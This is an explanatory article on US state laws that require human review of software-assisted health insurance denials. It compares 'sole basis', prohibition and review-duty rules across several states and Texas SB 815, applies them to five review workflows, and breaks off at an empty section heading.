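# Human review as a safeguard for automated decisions: what "sole basis" rules require of health insurers

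## How an insurer decides on coverage and where software enters

Human review of automated decisions is a legal safeguard for people whose credit, benefits or medical cover depends partly on software. Organisations may use the software, but a person must take part before they issue an unfavourable decision. Many laws prohibit using the software's output as the "sole basis" of the decision. The protection this gives depends on what the person does, which can range from rereading the whole file to clicking a button.

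Health insurance in the United States is a useful case to study because insurers there refuse to pay for care millions of times a year, and patients have sued over the software behind some of those refusals. A growing number of states have also updated their insurance laws to address artificial intelligence (AI), according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health-policy research organisation KFF.

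### One request, from order to appeal

Suppose a doctor orders an MRI for a patient with back pain. Health plans pay for many services only if the insurer approves them beforehand, a step called prior authorization. The doctor's office sends the insurer a request with the diagnosis and supporting records. According to *Understanding Medical Necessity*, a consumer guide from the state regulator, the Maryland Insurance Administration, the doctor's order is the first evidence that the patient needs the service. If the insurer wants more evidence, it may ask for a "letter of medical necessity", which it typically reviews alongside the medical records and the plan's medical policy.

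This assessment of whether the care is medically necessary is called utilization review. Insurers also do it during treatment (concurrent review, for example when a patient needs another week in a rehabilitation unit) and afterward (retrospective review).

The insurer can approve the scan, ask for more information or refuse. Some refusals are purely administrative because the plan excludes the service for every patient. A full or partial refusal because the insurer considers the care unnecessary for this patient is a denial, which many statutes call an "adverse determination". KFF notes that state laws on AI in coverage decisions deal almost entirely with utilization review and may not cover administrative refusals.

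A rule from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2024), with deadlines that began to apply in January 2026, gives Medicare Advantage plans (private plans that provide Medicare benefits) and Medicaid programmes seven calendar days to answer a standard request and 72 hours to answer an urgent one. They must also give a specific reason for a denial. The rule does not apply to drugs. In 2025, before the deadlines applied, the median standard request took about a day, according to a KFF analysis of 14 insurers with about 71 million enrollees (MedCity News, 2026). Those insurers denied 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in Medicaid managed care and 18% in the Affordable Care Act marketplaces for private plans.

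A patient who receives a denial can file an internal appeal, which asks the insurer to reconsider. People with private coverage can then seek external review by an entity independent of the plan. Medicare and Medicaid have their own appeal procedures.

Few patients appeal a denial. Medicare Advantage insurers received nearly 53 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and 80.7% of the appeals overturned the insurer's first decision. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that appeals of the other denials would have succeeded as often. Nobody contested about 3.6 million of the denials, so the insurer's first review was the only one those patients received.

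### Why medical necessity calls for judgement

Medical necessity is the standard that care must meet, given the patient's condition, for a health plan to pay for it. Plans write their own definitions, but they are similar. A common one comes from a settlement that Aetna, Cigna, Humana and other large insurers accepted in a class action filed in 2000. The Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Essential Health Benefits* (2012) reproduces it. To qualify, care must be something a physician "exercising prudent clinical judgment" would provide to prevent, diagnose or treat an illness. It must also follow generally accepted standards of medical practice and be clinically appropriate in type, frequency, extent, site and duration. It must not be mainly for convenience, or cost more than an alternative that is at least as likely to work.

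The definition of medical necessity concerns a particular patient, but a computer seems able to check the parts that are general facts, such as whether a cheaper test exists and most of what counts as accepted practice. In *Mario v. P & C Food Markets* (2002), a federal appeals court held that, unless the plan specifies otherwise, medical necessity entails "an individual assessment rather than a general determination" of what ordinarily works. Alan Garber, a physician and health-policy researcher who spoke at the Institute's workshop, likewise said that once a discussion goes beyond the individual case, it is about coverage policy, not medical necessity.

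The court still allowed a plan to use general evidence to show that a treatment is unnecessary in the usual case. The patient and the physician then have to show how this patient differs. The Institute of Medicine's *Essential Health Benefits* (2012) quotes this passage of the ruling.

In the back scan example, suppose the insurer's guideline calls for six weeks of physiotherapy before an MRI. A program can search the billing records for the physiotherapy, but it will find nothing if the patient paid privately. The guideline may also be a poor fit for a patient with a history of cancer, for whom waiting is more dangerous. Someone has to notice these facts and decide how much they count. Garber called this the "Achilles heel" of reliance on evidence, because medical research shows much more about averages than about which patients depart from them.

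*Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) warns that software trained on an insurer's past decisions may treat wrongful denials of similar requests as correct answers.

None of this proves that only a human could make the judgement. Software that reads free-text notes may well pick up the cancer history that a billing check misses, and a tired reviewer may overlook it. The passage from *Mario* requires an individual assessment but does not specify who or what must perform it, and the requirement that a person do it comes from other rules.

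### What insurers use software for

The best evidence on how widely insurers use AI comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of US state insurance regulators. Its *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* covers 93 companies, of which 78 (84%) reported using AI or machine learning. Sixteen states sent out the questions in October 2024, with answers due by late January 2025. They chose companies with more than $250 million in premiums in 2023 or a significant share of a participating state's market.

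That figure is often cited in arguments about denials, but it is easy to misread because it covers ten areas of an insurer's business, including marketing, pricing and fraud detection. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), a memo for the regulators, points out that it also includes generalized linear models, a standard family of statistical regressions. The regulators excluded scorecards that map a person's characteristics to a decision by fixed rules, so an insurer could in principle deny requests automatically with such simple software and still report no AI.

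The answers on prior authorization are more to the point. Humphreys gives the number of companies that were using AI to approve or deny requests, planning to, or exploring the idea:

| Type of policy | Companies selling it | AI to approve | AI to deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 76 | 52 | 9 |
| Small employer | 67 | 47 | 7 |
| Large employer | 66 | 45 | 5 |
| Student | 18 | 14 | 2 |

Many of these projects were not yet in production. For individual policies, 29 of the 52 companies were using a system for approvals, and four of the nine were using one for denials. The counts are rough, since only 18 companies reported having prior authorization AI in production when the regulators asked a more general question. They are also almost two years old, and use has probably grown.

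The companies' written answers to NAIC help show where insurers use software in handling a request. Much of the software works at intake, pulling data from faxed documents, checking whether the medical record is complete and sorting what comes in. Other software marks passages in the record for a clinician to read. A model from one vendor, Cohere, compares a new request with past ones that clinicians reviewed and estimates the probability that the new one meets the standard of medical necessity. If the probability passes a set threshold, the system approves the request. An insurer could use the same kind of estimate to recommend a denial or to deny a request automatically, but several companies wrote that the only automatic decisions they allow are approvals.

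This lopsidedness is reasonable. Insurers approve most requests anyway, so Mello and colleagues consider the clear ones well suited to automation, which spares patients a delay and frees reviewers for harder cases. A wrong denial is also more serious than a wrong approval, because it can leave a patient without care, while a wrong approval costs the insurer the price of a scan.

### Five workflows

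Decision support is software that informs a person, who then decides. In an automated decision, the software determines the outcome, whether or not a person formally issues it. Actual arrangements range between the two, and five workflows cover most of that range.

- Workflow A: software denies and no person looks. This is an automated decision in the plainest sense, and it doesn't require advanced technology. The US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk by an automated process, with no individual evaluation of medical necessity. KFF notes that the allegations did not necessarily involve AI. The case ended in a settlement, with a fund for the patients.
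- Workflow B: a clinician gives batch sign-off. Software selects the requests to deny, and the clinician approves many denials at once without opening the individual files. Each denial has a professional's name on it, but the software has fixed the outcome, so this too is an automated decision.
- Workflow C: a clinician opens the file, but the insurer expects the clinician to follow the software's recommendation. On paper this is decision support. How far it is so in practice depends on what happens to a reviewer who disagrees.
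- Workflow D: a clinician reads the file and reaches an independent judgement, with the software's output as one input. The clinician can reject the output and sometimes does.
- Workflow E: software approves the easy requests and a clinician decides the rest unaided. The approvals are automated decisions, while every denial is a person's own.

C and D are the hardest to tell apart from outside. Both leave an opened file, a recommendation and a signature, and a high rate of agreement could mean that the software is good or that the reviewer has stopped checking. Mello and colleagues describe two ways in which a review can slide from D towards C. To cut costs, insurers may press reviewers to follow the recommendation. Even without that pressure, the software may assemble and summarise the evidence, giving the reviewer an idea of the "right" answer before they read anything else.

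The commissioners' survey doesn't show how common each workflow is. The regulators asked companies what share of their algorithms ran with no human intervention, what share suggested an answer to a person who decides, and what share only supplied information. Of the 84 companies that answered, 54 put the fully automatic share at zero, and another 21 put it at 5%. These answers cover every kind of business decision, including many unrelated to denials. A company could also truthfully describe workflow B, C or D as a model that advises a human decision-maker.

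Workflow E comes close to what Mello and colleagues recommend. They want insurers to attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals, and that a medical professional assesses more complex requests without an AI-made summary or a recommendation to deny. The software may still influence the review, because a clinician who knows that it approves the easy requests also knows that it did not approve this one, and may read the file more sceptically.

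### Three kinds of rule

Lawmakers have set different rules on how much software may contribute to a denial. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (Kansas Legislative Research Department, 2026) includes an example of each in its summaries of state laws.

A prohibition forbids software from making a given kind of decision or from contributing to it. Texas has such a law. Any prohibition on software denials applies to workflow A, and one that bars every contribution also applies to C and D. Workflow E is still allowed because automatic approvals can continue.

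A sole-basis rule, such as Nebraska's, forbids denials based only on software output but permits denials based partly on it. It clearly forbids A and allows D. Batch sign-off and review by a clinician who is expected to agree are the difficult cases, because their legality under the rule depends on whether a signature or a quick look at the file counts as a further basis for the decision.

A review duty specifies what a human reviewer must examine and decide before the insurer issues a denial. Arizona, for example, requires a health care provider to review the request independently first. A duty to examine the individual file rules out B, and a duty of independent judgement also rules out C, at least if a regulator can tell C from D. A review duty need not restrict what the software shows the reviewer.

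All three kinds of state rules miss a large group of patients. Federal law generally exempts employers' self-insured plans from state insurance law, and most workers with coverage through a job are in such a plan, according to KFF. The federal standard for those plans is a "full and fair" review of each claim, but no federal guidance yet explains what that means when an insurer uses AI. Many insurers pledged in 2025 that medical professionals would review prior authorization denials made on clinical grounds. The pledge is voluntary, and Sausser and Rayasam (2026) report in *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* that some insurers declined to sign its update a year later.

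## Nebraska's "sole basis" law and the other state laws

Nebraska's sole-basis rule is one sentence in the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025), or LB 77, a long law on prior authorization. Under section 12, an "artificial intelligence-based algorithm" may not be "the sole basis of a utilization review agent's decision" when the agent decides to "deny, delay, or modify health care services" because of medical necessity, "in whole or in part". The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *Nebraska § 44-5443* (2026), Counsel Stack's online copy of that section of the state code.

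### Whom the rule binds and which decisions it covers

The rule applies to utilization review agents, a term LB 77 takes from an older statute. LB 77 doesn't separately mention insurers that review requests in-house, but they very likely count as agents, because the same law forbids agents to require prior authorization for emergency care, and insurers are the ones who impose such requirements.

The rule covers modifying or delaying a service as well as refusing it. An insurer modifies a service if it approves ten physiotherapy sessions when the doctor asked for twenty, and delays a service if it holds up the request.

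"In whole or in part" describes the reason for the decision, so an insurer that cites both a missing form and a lack of medical necessity is still subject to the rule. The phrase doesn't describe how much the software contributes. The bill summary in the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2025) confuses this by extending the rule to decisions "whether the AI is used entirely or partially". That can't be right, since an algorithm that supplies only part of the basis is not the sole basis.

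LB 77 does not define "artificial intelligence-based algorithm". A model trained on past coverage decisions surely qualifies, but a fixed rule that rejects any back scan without six weeks of physiotherapy in the billing records may not, even though it can produce the same denial.

Section 12 also doesn't mention a person. It requires some basis besides the algorithm, and an insurer could argue that a conventional billing check supplies one with no human involved. For prior authorization, however, section 4 requires a physician to make every denial, or a clinical peer (a provider in the same or a similar specialty) if the requesting provider is not a physician. Section 4 doesn't apply when an insurer reviews care after treatment, which leaves only the sole-basis rule. It is unclear whether that rule applies either, because refusing to pay for a scan the patient has already had may not count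 as denying a "health care service".

### Two readings of "sole basis"

Suppose an algorithm marks 60 requests for scans as unnecessary, and a physician approves all 60 denials from a list without opening any of the files. Whether the algorithm was the sole basis for those denials depends on whether the physician's approval counts as a basis.

On a formal reading, the algorithm was not the sole basis for the denials, because each one also required the approval of a physician, who could have withheld it. On this reading, any human step satisfies the rule.

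On a substantive reading, the basis of a decision is the set of reasons for it. The physician's signature gives the denial legal authority but adds no reason, so the software is still the sole basis. Asked why the 37th patient didn't need a scan, the physician could honestly say only that the algorithm had selected that patient.

The formal reading is easier to enforce, because a regulator can check for a signature without working out what the physician was thinking. It also has some support in the rest of LB 77. Section 5 requires a physician who hears an appeal to consider "all known clinical aspects" of the case, including the pertinent medical records. Section 4 sets no such requirement for the first denial, and a court could infer that legislators left it out on purpose.

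The substantive reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "basis", and it keeps section 12 from being redundant for prior authorization denials. Section 4 already requires a physician to make each of these denials. If a signature were enough under section 12, any insurer that complied with section 4 would automatically comply with the AI rule too. Courts generally avoid interpretations that make a provision redundant. This argument isn't conclusive, because section 12 would still matter for delays and for reviews after treatment. But the substantive reading also fits another part of section 4, which lets the patient's doctor ask to discuss a denial with the physician responsible for it. The discussion would be of little use if that physician had never seen the file.

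On balance, the substantive reading fits the law better, but even this reading guarantees little. "Sole" means "only", so software is no longer the sole basis for a denial once there is a second reason, however weak. If the physician opens the file, confirms that it contains no record of physiotherapy and signs, the medical record becomes a second basis, even if the physician missed a note about cancer that should have changed the outcome. But if the physician read only a summary written by the same software, the software is still the sole basis, because every reason came from it.

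One practical test would be whether anything in the patient's record could have changed the reviewer's decision. A review would fail this test if the reviewer never saw the record, or if the insurer expected the reviewer to agree with the automated decision whatever the record contained.

### No authoritative answer yet

Nebraska's insurance regulator has repeated the rule without interpreting it. The Nebraska Department of Insurance's *New prior-authorization form to be utilized starting Jan. 2026* (2025) describes LB 77 as prohibiting denials "based solely on artificial intelligence". California's law is different, and guidance from the California Department of Insurance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), refers to the software as "decision support tools". The term implies that a person makes the decision, but doesn't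 specify how much that person has to do.

Lawyers who advise insurers haven't clarified what "solely" means either. *AI and Insurance Claims* (Young, 2026) says insurers may not base decisions "solely" on an algorithm but doesn't define the word. Two broader law-firm surveys, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) and *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (National Law Review, 2026), cite no court ruling on any of the state clauses. Courts have had little time to issue one, because Nebraska's rule is less than a year old and similar laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah don't take effect until January 1, 2027.

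### Laws that leave the content of the review open

Iowa's rule is the closest to Nebraska's. Under the Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635* (2026), software may initially review a request but may not be "the sole basis" for denying, delaying or downgrading it on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer downgrades a request by moving an urgent case into the standard queue or substituting a lower level of care.

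From January 2027, Iowa will also require a physician in the same or a similar specialty to make any denial of a physician's request and sign a statement of specific reasons. This should make it more awkward to sign off denials in batches, though software could draft the statements. Like Nebraska's law, Iowa's explicitly requires reviewers to consider medical records for appeals but not for initial denials. If appeals are as rare under these state laws as in Medicare Advantage, that duty will apply to only a small minority of denials.

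The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) describes the human step in more detail. An insurer may not issue a denial "solely on the output" of an AI system "without human review and approval" by a professional competent in the clinical issues, so approval without review is not enough. But the clause doesn't specify that the professional must read the patient's record, and the only document it mentions is the plan's terms of coverage.

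The law's opening declaration sets a stricter standard. Lawmakers wrote that clinicians should be able to "exercise professional judgment and ethical reasoning" and warned against relying on AI "without meaningful human oversight". Courts can use such a declaration to interpret an ambiguous clause, so it supports the substantive reading in Colorado.

The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) contained a "sole basis" rule when it first passed the Senate, but lawmakers later replaced it. The final text bars software from issuing a denial until a qualified person "conducts a utilization review in which a clinical peer participates". The software may never "supersede the judgment" of that peer.

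The new wording sets an order of events, which a regulator can check more easily than the basis of a decision. However, "participates" is a weak verb because a peer can participate in a review without making the decision. The wording may also change existing practice only modestly. A 2021 Georgia law already required a clinical peer to review denials, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia lawmakers eye AI laws amid warnings from the White House* (2026).

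The enacted text of the Georgia bill is headed Senate Bill 444, and a legislative tracker entry, LegiPlex's *Georgia Senate Bill SB444* (2026), uses the same number, but Silverboard and colleagues call it SB 544.

### Laws that require independent judgement

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to "individually review the denial" before the insurer refuses a claim or a prior authorization request as medically unnecessary. The director must form an independent medical judgement and may not "rely solely" on recommendations from any other source. The law doesn't mention AI, and the duty is the same whether the recommendation comes from a neural network, a billing rule or a nurse.

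The Arizona House passed an earlier version of the bill, which provided that AI "may not be used to deny" care for any reason that involves medical judgement. That version also required a health care provider to review each case individually and made it unprofessional conduct to issue a denial without that review. The final law dropped the ban and the professional sanction but added a requirement of independent judgement.

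The Utah Legislature used nearly the same words in its *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026), or SB 319. Whoever issues a denial must exercise independent medical judgement and must not rely solely on recommendations from "any other source". In the National Law Review article's interpretation, those sources include AI. An awkward exception appears to lift the duty of independent judgement from a reviewer who lacks knowledge of the patient's condition and consults a specialist instead. Legislators may have meant only that consulting a specialist doesn't compromise a reviewer's independence. The ban on sole reliance applies either way.

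Nebraska's law limits the algorithm's role in the decision, so an insurer can point to a signature as a further basis. In the Arizona and Utah laws, "solely" limits what the reviewer may rely on. A physician who signs a list without opening the files has relied solely on the list, so it is hard to argue that a signature alone satisfies those laws.

### Laws that specify what the reviewer must examine

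Under California's law, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 1120* (2024), software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care "based, in whole or in part, on medical necessity". The phrase "in whole or in part" describes how far the decision rests on medical necessity. It is easy to misread as describing the software's role, which would mean that California prohibits software from contributing to a denial at all.

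The phrase qualifies medical necessity, as it does in Nebraska. It also appears in the section's opening subdivision, which describes insurers' reviews in general and doesn't mention software, so there it can only refer to the grounds for a decision. Another provision requires that the software not "supplant" clinicians' decision-making, which would be odd to add if the software could not assist them. In Texas's 2025 law, by contrast, "wholly or partly" refers to the software's role.

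California still goes further than Nebraska. Only a competent physician or other licensed professional may determine medical necessity, and must do so by "reviewing and considering" the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Three insurer trade associations opposed the bill unless legislators removed the clinician's final approval, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024).

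The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), which took effect in June, adopts the same list of things to consider and adds that AI may not be "the sole means" of denying, delaying or modifying care. A "means" is an instrument rather than a reason, so a signature more easily counts as a second means than as a second basis. Alone, this wording would favour the formal reading, but the duty to examine the case makes the difference between "means" and "basis" less important.

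The Washington law defines AI as machine learning and related technologies, which might leave out simpler software such as a fixed billing rule. A separate sentence deals with such software by barring insurers from using "algorithms" to deny care as medically unnecessary "without human review".

Indiana's law is narrower. It covers downcoding, which is when an insurer pays for a cheaper level of service than the provider billed. The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) prohibits insurers from using an automated tool as the sole basis for downcoding a claim on grounds of medical necessity unless an "employee or contractor" of the insurer reviews the patient's medical record. Silverboard and colleagues describe this reviewer as a healthcare professional, but the Act doesn't require one, so the reviewer may be unable to interpret the record. Colorado's law requires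 a qualified reviewer but doesn't require that person to look at the record.

### How the five workflows fare

The table shows how five of these laws apply to the workflows described earlier. In each case, an insurer subject to the state law is handling a prior authorization request, and any denial concerns medical necessity. The Colorado and Utah columns show the law in effect from January 2027.

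| Workflow | Nebraska | California | Washington | Colorado | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: software denies, nobody looks | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| B: clinician signs a batch, files unopened | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden |
| C: clinician opens the file, insurer expects agreement | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Forbidden |
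| D: clinician reaches an independent judgement | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| E: software approves, clinician decides the rest | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Batch sign-off (workflow B) fails in California and Washington because the clinician has not reviewed the patient's history or circumstances. It fails in Utah because the clinician has made no judgement about the patient. In Nebraska it passes under the formal reading of "sole basis" but fails under the substantive one. Section 4 doesn't resolve this, since it is debatable whether a physician who clicks once has "made" 60 decisions. In Colorado the clinician has clearly approved the denials, but a court would have to decide whether reading a list amounts to reviewing them. The declaration about professional judgement suggests it does not.

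Workflow C is harder to classify because the clinician does open the file. The text of Utah's law forbids it, since a reviewer who agrees because the employer expects it is not exercising independent judgement. In California, an insurer could show that the clinician looked at everything on the list. A patient could reply that someone who is not free to disagree hasn't "considered" the material, and that the software has supplanted the clinician. Washington's lawmakers left out the provision on supplanting, so the patient's case is weaker there. Colorado's rule comes closest to permitting C, because the clinician has reviewed and approved the denial.

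In Nebraska, whether C is legal again depends on how "sole basis" is read. Section 13 of LB 77 removes the crudest pressure on reviewers by barring agents from rewarding or penalising them according to how many denials they issue. But an insurer that scored reviewers on how often they agreed with the software might still comply, because agreement can mean approving a request as well as denying one.

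California's treatment of workflow E is unclear because only a clinician may make "a determination of medical necessity", and an approval is arguably such a determination. The table is based on a narrower reading, in which this rule doesn't cover approvals, because the sentence containing the rule refers back to a provision about denying and modifying requests, and another provision lets health plan staff approve them.

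### Why approvals remain automatic

Most of these laws restrict denials and leave insurers largely free to automate approvals. Lawmakers in Washington and Colorado said so expressly, while those in Nebraska and Utah regulated only unfavourable decisions. Even before SB 1120, California let only clinicians deny requests but allowed other staff to approve them. SB 1120 extended that distinction to software.

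Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored the Washington bill, defended the distinction on moral grounds, arguing that only physicians should be able to deny care because "they've taken an oath to do no harm" (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law*, 2026). Her argument is weakened because the law also lets other licensed health professionals issue denials, and because having taken an oath does not show that a reviewer has read the file.

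Insurers' incentives better justify the law's focus on denials. An insurer loses money on a wrong approval, so it already has a reason to check that software doesn't approve too much. A wrong denial saves it money unless the patient appeals. The law therefore adds a check on denials, which the insurer has the least reason to check itself.

Medical and hospital groups supported LB 77 at its hearing, while Blue Cross Blue Shield Nebraska, the pharmacy benefit manager Prime Therapeutics and the state's insurance federation opposed it. Neither side had much reason to ask for limits on automating approvals, since doctors want approvals to be quick and insurers want them to cost little to process.

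Wrong approvals can also cause harm, since unnecessary treatment can injure a patient and its cost raises everyone's premiums. California, Washington and Colorado placed some conditions on the software itself, and these also apply when it approves a request. For example, the software must take account of the individual's clinical history and must not rely only on data about groups.

Automatic approval also raises an unsettled question under the laws that cover delays. If software approves most scans within seconds and sends the rest to a queue for human review, the patients in the queue wait longer because of the software's output. An insurer would reply that the software has only sped up the other cases, and that the queue exists because the law requires a clinician. That is the more sensible interpretation as long as the insurer meets the deadlines for a decision, but it would be harder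 to defend if the insurer regularly missed them.

### Patients and denials outside these laws

The exemption for employers' self-insured plans, also called self-funded plans, comes from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on workplace benefits. In a self-insured plan, the employer pays for care and usually hires an insurer to process the claims. In a fully insured plan, the employer buys a policy and the insurer pays for care. ERISA overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans. It makes an exception for state insurance regulation, but it doesn't let states treat a self-insured plan as an insurer.

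Two patients in Omaha could therefore carry cards from the same insurer, receive the same denial from the same software and have different rights. The Nebraska Department of Insurance applies its new prior authorization forms only to "fully insured plans". In a separate part of LB 77, on tests for biological markers of disease, legislators included self-funded plans "to the extent not preempted by federal law", but the section on AI has no such phrase. Another state's 2026 law expressly excludes self-insured ERISA plans, according to *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026). The state can't require an insurer to use the same review process for self-funded plans, but the insurer may find it simpler to use one process for all its customers, and workers in those plans would then benefit too.

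The laws also have gaps in their coverage of public programmes. Washington's law covers public employees but not yet Medicaid managed care, although legislators said they intended to add it. Indiana's downcoding rules exclude Medicaid. California's rules apply to Medicaid managed care only if the state obtains any federal approvals it needs.

Even in a covered plan, these laws generally don't reach administrative refusals, such as one for a missing document. The Arizona House's version would have covered decisions about whether a treatment is experimental, but the final text doesn't mention them. The line between administrative and medical denials matters because insurers choose the reason they give. If software rejects a scan for "insufficient documentation" when it has the records but rates them too weak to justify the scan, the insurer has made a medical judgement under an administrative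 label. The words "in whole or in part" in the Nebraska and California rules cover decisions made for partly medical reasons, but someone still has to discover that the reason was partly medical.

The federal government may also try to remove state AI rules altogether. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for legislation to override them. The White House was still warning states in March 2026, when Georgia's legislature debated its bill. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and in late May Silverboard and colleagues wrote that Congress had yet to pass significant legislation on AI in health care. Georgia's bill became law in May and Colorado's in June. The National Law Review survey in July reported no federal challenge to the Georgia, Iowa,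 Utah or Washington laws.

A state law's exposure to federal preemption depends partly on how it is written. A federal ban on state AI laws would threaten section 12 of LB 77, which regulates only AI. The ban would be much harder to apply to section 4, which requires a physician to make the denial whatever technology the insurer uses. LB 77 also has a severability clause, meant to preserve the rest of the law if a court strikes down one part. Arizona's law would also be hard to preempt this way because it regulates the medical director and does not mention software.

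## Texas Senate Bill 815: from "sole basis" to "wholly or partly"

In 2025, Texas legislators considered both a sole-basis rule and a prohibition in successive drafts of one bill. Senator Charles Schwertner, a Republican from Georgetown, filed Senate Bill 815 on January 16. By March 26 the Senate had rewritten the bill's central sentence twice, and the version it passed that day became law.

According to Becker's *Texas bill takes aim at AI-based coverage denials*, Schwertner argued for the bill by telling the television station KXAN that AI "should not be used to make critical, sometimes life-saving decisions" about a patient's care. That remark points towards a prohibition, but he also warned against relying on AI "solely", which points towards a sole-basis rule.

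### Three drafts in ten weeks

As filed, Schwertner's *S.B. No. 815* (2025) used almost the same wording as Nebraska's law. It barred utilization review agents from using an AI-based algorithm as "the sole basis" for refusing, delaying or changing care, "wholly or partly", on grounds of medical necessity. In this version, "wholly or partly" described how much of the care the insurer refused. The bill also reserved determinations of medical necessity to physicians and other licensed providers, and it let the state insurance commissioner audit an agent's use of AI at any time.

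The Senate's Business and Commerce Committee replaced this with a much stricter text and approved it by nine votes to two. The substitute, Schwertner and Cook's *S.B. No. 815* (2025), barred agents from using an automated decision system "in any way" to make, suggest or recommend a denial, or to help a person make one. Only a licensed provider could issue a denial. If a physician had requested the care, the reviewer had to be a physician with an unrestricted Texas licence and the same or a similar specialty. Insurers also had to disclose whether and how AI was used in the claims process, in the explanation of benefits they send to patients and doctors.

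The committee reported that text on March 13. When Schwertner asked the full Senate to take up the bill on March 26, five senators voted against considering it. He then offered an amendment, printed in full in the Texas Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025), that reduced the prohibition's list of verbs to "make" and removed both the disclosure duty and the specialty requirement. Senators adopted the amendment by voice vote and passed the bill 30–0, with all five opponents now in favour. The Journal doesn't record a reason for the amendment, but the votes suggest that it persuaded the five to support the bill.

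The engrossed version of Schwertner's *S.B. No. 815*, which the Senate sent to the House, already had the final wording. The House passed it 116 to 13 on May 24, and LegiPlex's *Texas Senate Bill SB815* (2025) dates the governor's action to June 20. The law applies to health plans issued or renewed on or after January 1, 2026.

The central sentence of the enacted bill forbids an agent to use an automated decision system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". "Wholly or partly" now describes the software's share in the decision. A separate subsection permits software for "administrative support or fraud-detection functions".

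The rewriting also changed which software and decisions the bill covered. The first draft left "artificial intelligence-based algorithm" undefined. The enacted law defines an automated decision system as an algorithm that uses "data-based analytics" to "make, suggest, or recommend" conclusions, whether or not it involves machine learning, so a fixed billing rule probably qualifies. But the law no longer mentions delays. It covers only a determination that care is unnecessary, inappropriate, experimental or investigational, so an insurer whose software only delays a request doesn't break this rule.

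### The five workflows under each draft

The table applies each draft to a prior authorization request, with any denial based on medical necessity.

| Workflow | As introduced | Committee substitute | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: software denies, nobody looks | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| B: clinician signs a batch, files unopened | Unclear | Forbidden | Very likely forbidden |
| C: clinician opens the file, insurer expects agreement | Unclear | Forbidden | Unclear |
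| D: clinician reaches an independent judgement, with software's output as one input | Permitted | Forbidden | Unclear |
| E: software approves, clinician decides the rest | Unclear | Permitted | Permitted |

The introduced bill treated workflows A to D as Nebraska's law does, because whether batch sign-off and expected agreement are allowed again depends on whether "sole basis" is read formally or substantively. Workflow E is unclear, as in California, because the bill let only licensed providers determine medical necessity, and an approval may count as such a determination. The mildest draft was therefore the only one that might have stopped insurers from automating approvals, though its drafters almost certainly did not intend this.

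The committee substitute is the easiest version to apply. Using software to recommend a denial, or to assist with one, violates it even if a physician then reads the file carefully. This rules out workflow D, which every law in the previous section's table permits. Workflow E is still allowed because the clinician works unaided, although the phrase "in any way" might have been a problem for an insurer that told its reviewers how the software had scored the requests it passed to them.

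Batch sign-off very likely violates the enacted law, because software that selects the denials has made at least part of each decision. Whether workflows C and D comply depends on what it means to make a decision "partly".

### Whether a recommendation can partly "make" a denial

Suppose software reads the back-pain patient's file and recommends a denial, and a physician reads the same file, agrees and signs. It is unclear whether the insurer has used the software to make the denial in part, because the definition of an automated decision system includes software that can "make, suggest, or recommend", but the prohibition uses only "make".

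An insurer has good arguments that the prohibition doesn't cover software that only makes recommendations. Courts usually presume that legislators who use different words mean different things, and Texas legislators used "recommend" in the definition but not in the prohibition a few lines later. The drafting history also supports this reading, because the Senate deleted language that forbade recommendations. The definition may be wider than the prohibition because the commissioner can audit software used in utilization review, and legislators wanted those audits to cover software that makes recommendations without forbidding insurers to use it.

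A patient could reply that "partly" must mean something. Existing Texas rules require a person to sign every denial, so software can contribute to a denial that appears lawful only by influencing the person who signs. If that influence never counts, it is hard to see how software could "partly" make a denial. The exemption for administrative support also seems unnecessary if the prohibition covers only the final decision, since support software doesn't make that decision. This second point is weaker, because legislators sometimes add unnecessary exemptions to reassure an industry.

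A middle reading fits the text better than either of these. A denial depends on several questions, such as whether the patient has tried physiotherapy, whether the guideline applies and whether anything in the history justifies an exception. Under this reading, software partly makes the denial if it settles one of these questions and the physician accepts the result without deciding it independently. For example, the physician might weigh the cancer history personally but accept the software's finding that the patient never had physiotherapy. If the physician decides every question independently and agrees with the software's recommendation, the physician has made the whole decision and the software's role was only advisory.

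This reading gives "partly" an effect and is consistent with the deletion of "recommend". It permits workflow D and forbids most instances of workflow C. But it makes the law's application depend on what the physician examined and decided, which a prohibition was supposed to make irrelevant. A regulator who adopts it must investigate the review as closely as under a review duty, with less statutory guidance on what the review must include.

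### Official analyses that describe the first draft

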